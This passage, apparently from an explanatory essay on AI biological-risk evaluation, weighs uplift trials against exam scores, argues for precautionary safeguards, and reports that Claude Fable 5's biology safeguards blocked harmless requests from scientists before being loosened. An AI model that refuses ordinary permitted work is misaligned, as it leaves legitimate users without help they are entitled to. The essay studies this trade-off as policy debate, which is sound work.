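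Trials can miss real uplift for the same reasons that exams can miss real capability. Beginners who ask poor questions elicit less than the model can do, and a determined attacker might learn to ask better ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Safeguards before the trials finish

Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while the participants were still at work. A developer that waited for such a trial before adding safeguards would leave each new model unprotected for most of its useful life. This is the main argument for acting on an exam score as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

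Whether precaution makes sense depends on what the safeguards cost and how much harm they would prevent. To continue the illustration, suppose that if a model gives uplift, its safeguards prevent harm worth ten times their cost. They are then worth having whenever the chance of uplift is above 10%. At 20%, the developer should use them before any exam, and a pass would not change that decision. Only a fail could justify removing them, so false reassurance is the more dangerous mistake. If the harm were a hundred times the cost, the safeguards would be worth keeping even after a fail lowered the chance of uplift to 1.6%.

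Critics of precaution can reply that most of the alarms would be false. In the first version of the example, 560 of the 756 models that pass, or 74%, give no uplift. Each would get safeguards that protect nobody and hinder ordinary users. Repeated warnings about harmless models might also lead people to ignore a later warning that is justified.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on Fable 5 sometimes catch harmless requests, which a less capable model then answers. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average across all subjects, but biologists presumably ran into them more often. Two months later Anthropic cut the blocks on biology by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 still didn't help with virology or toxicology, even for scientists with good reasons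 to work in those fields.

That change also supports the precautionary side, since it shows that a developer can loosen safeguards that prove too strict within weeks. Nobody can undo an attack, so a pass on a weak exam can be a good enough reason for temporary safeguards.

Temporary safeguards need a result that would end or tighten them, and uplift trials could supply it. Anthropic says it may skip these trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change its assessment. That saves effort, but trials of frontier models then need to be large enough to be informative. The outside *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* asked Anthropic to expand its tests with people. Mowshowitz agreed with the company's decision on Mythos 5.2's biological risk but wanted to know what score would have changed it. Anthropic had given such a figure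 for Mythos Preview's virus-recovery trial, an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures.
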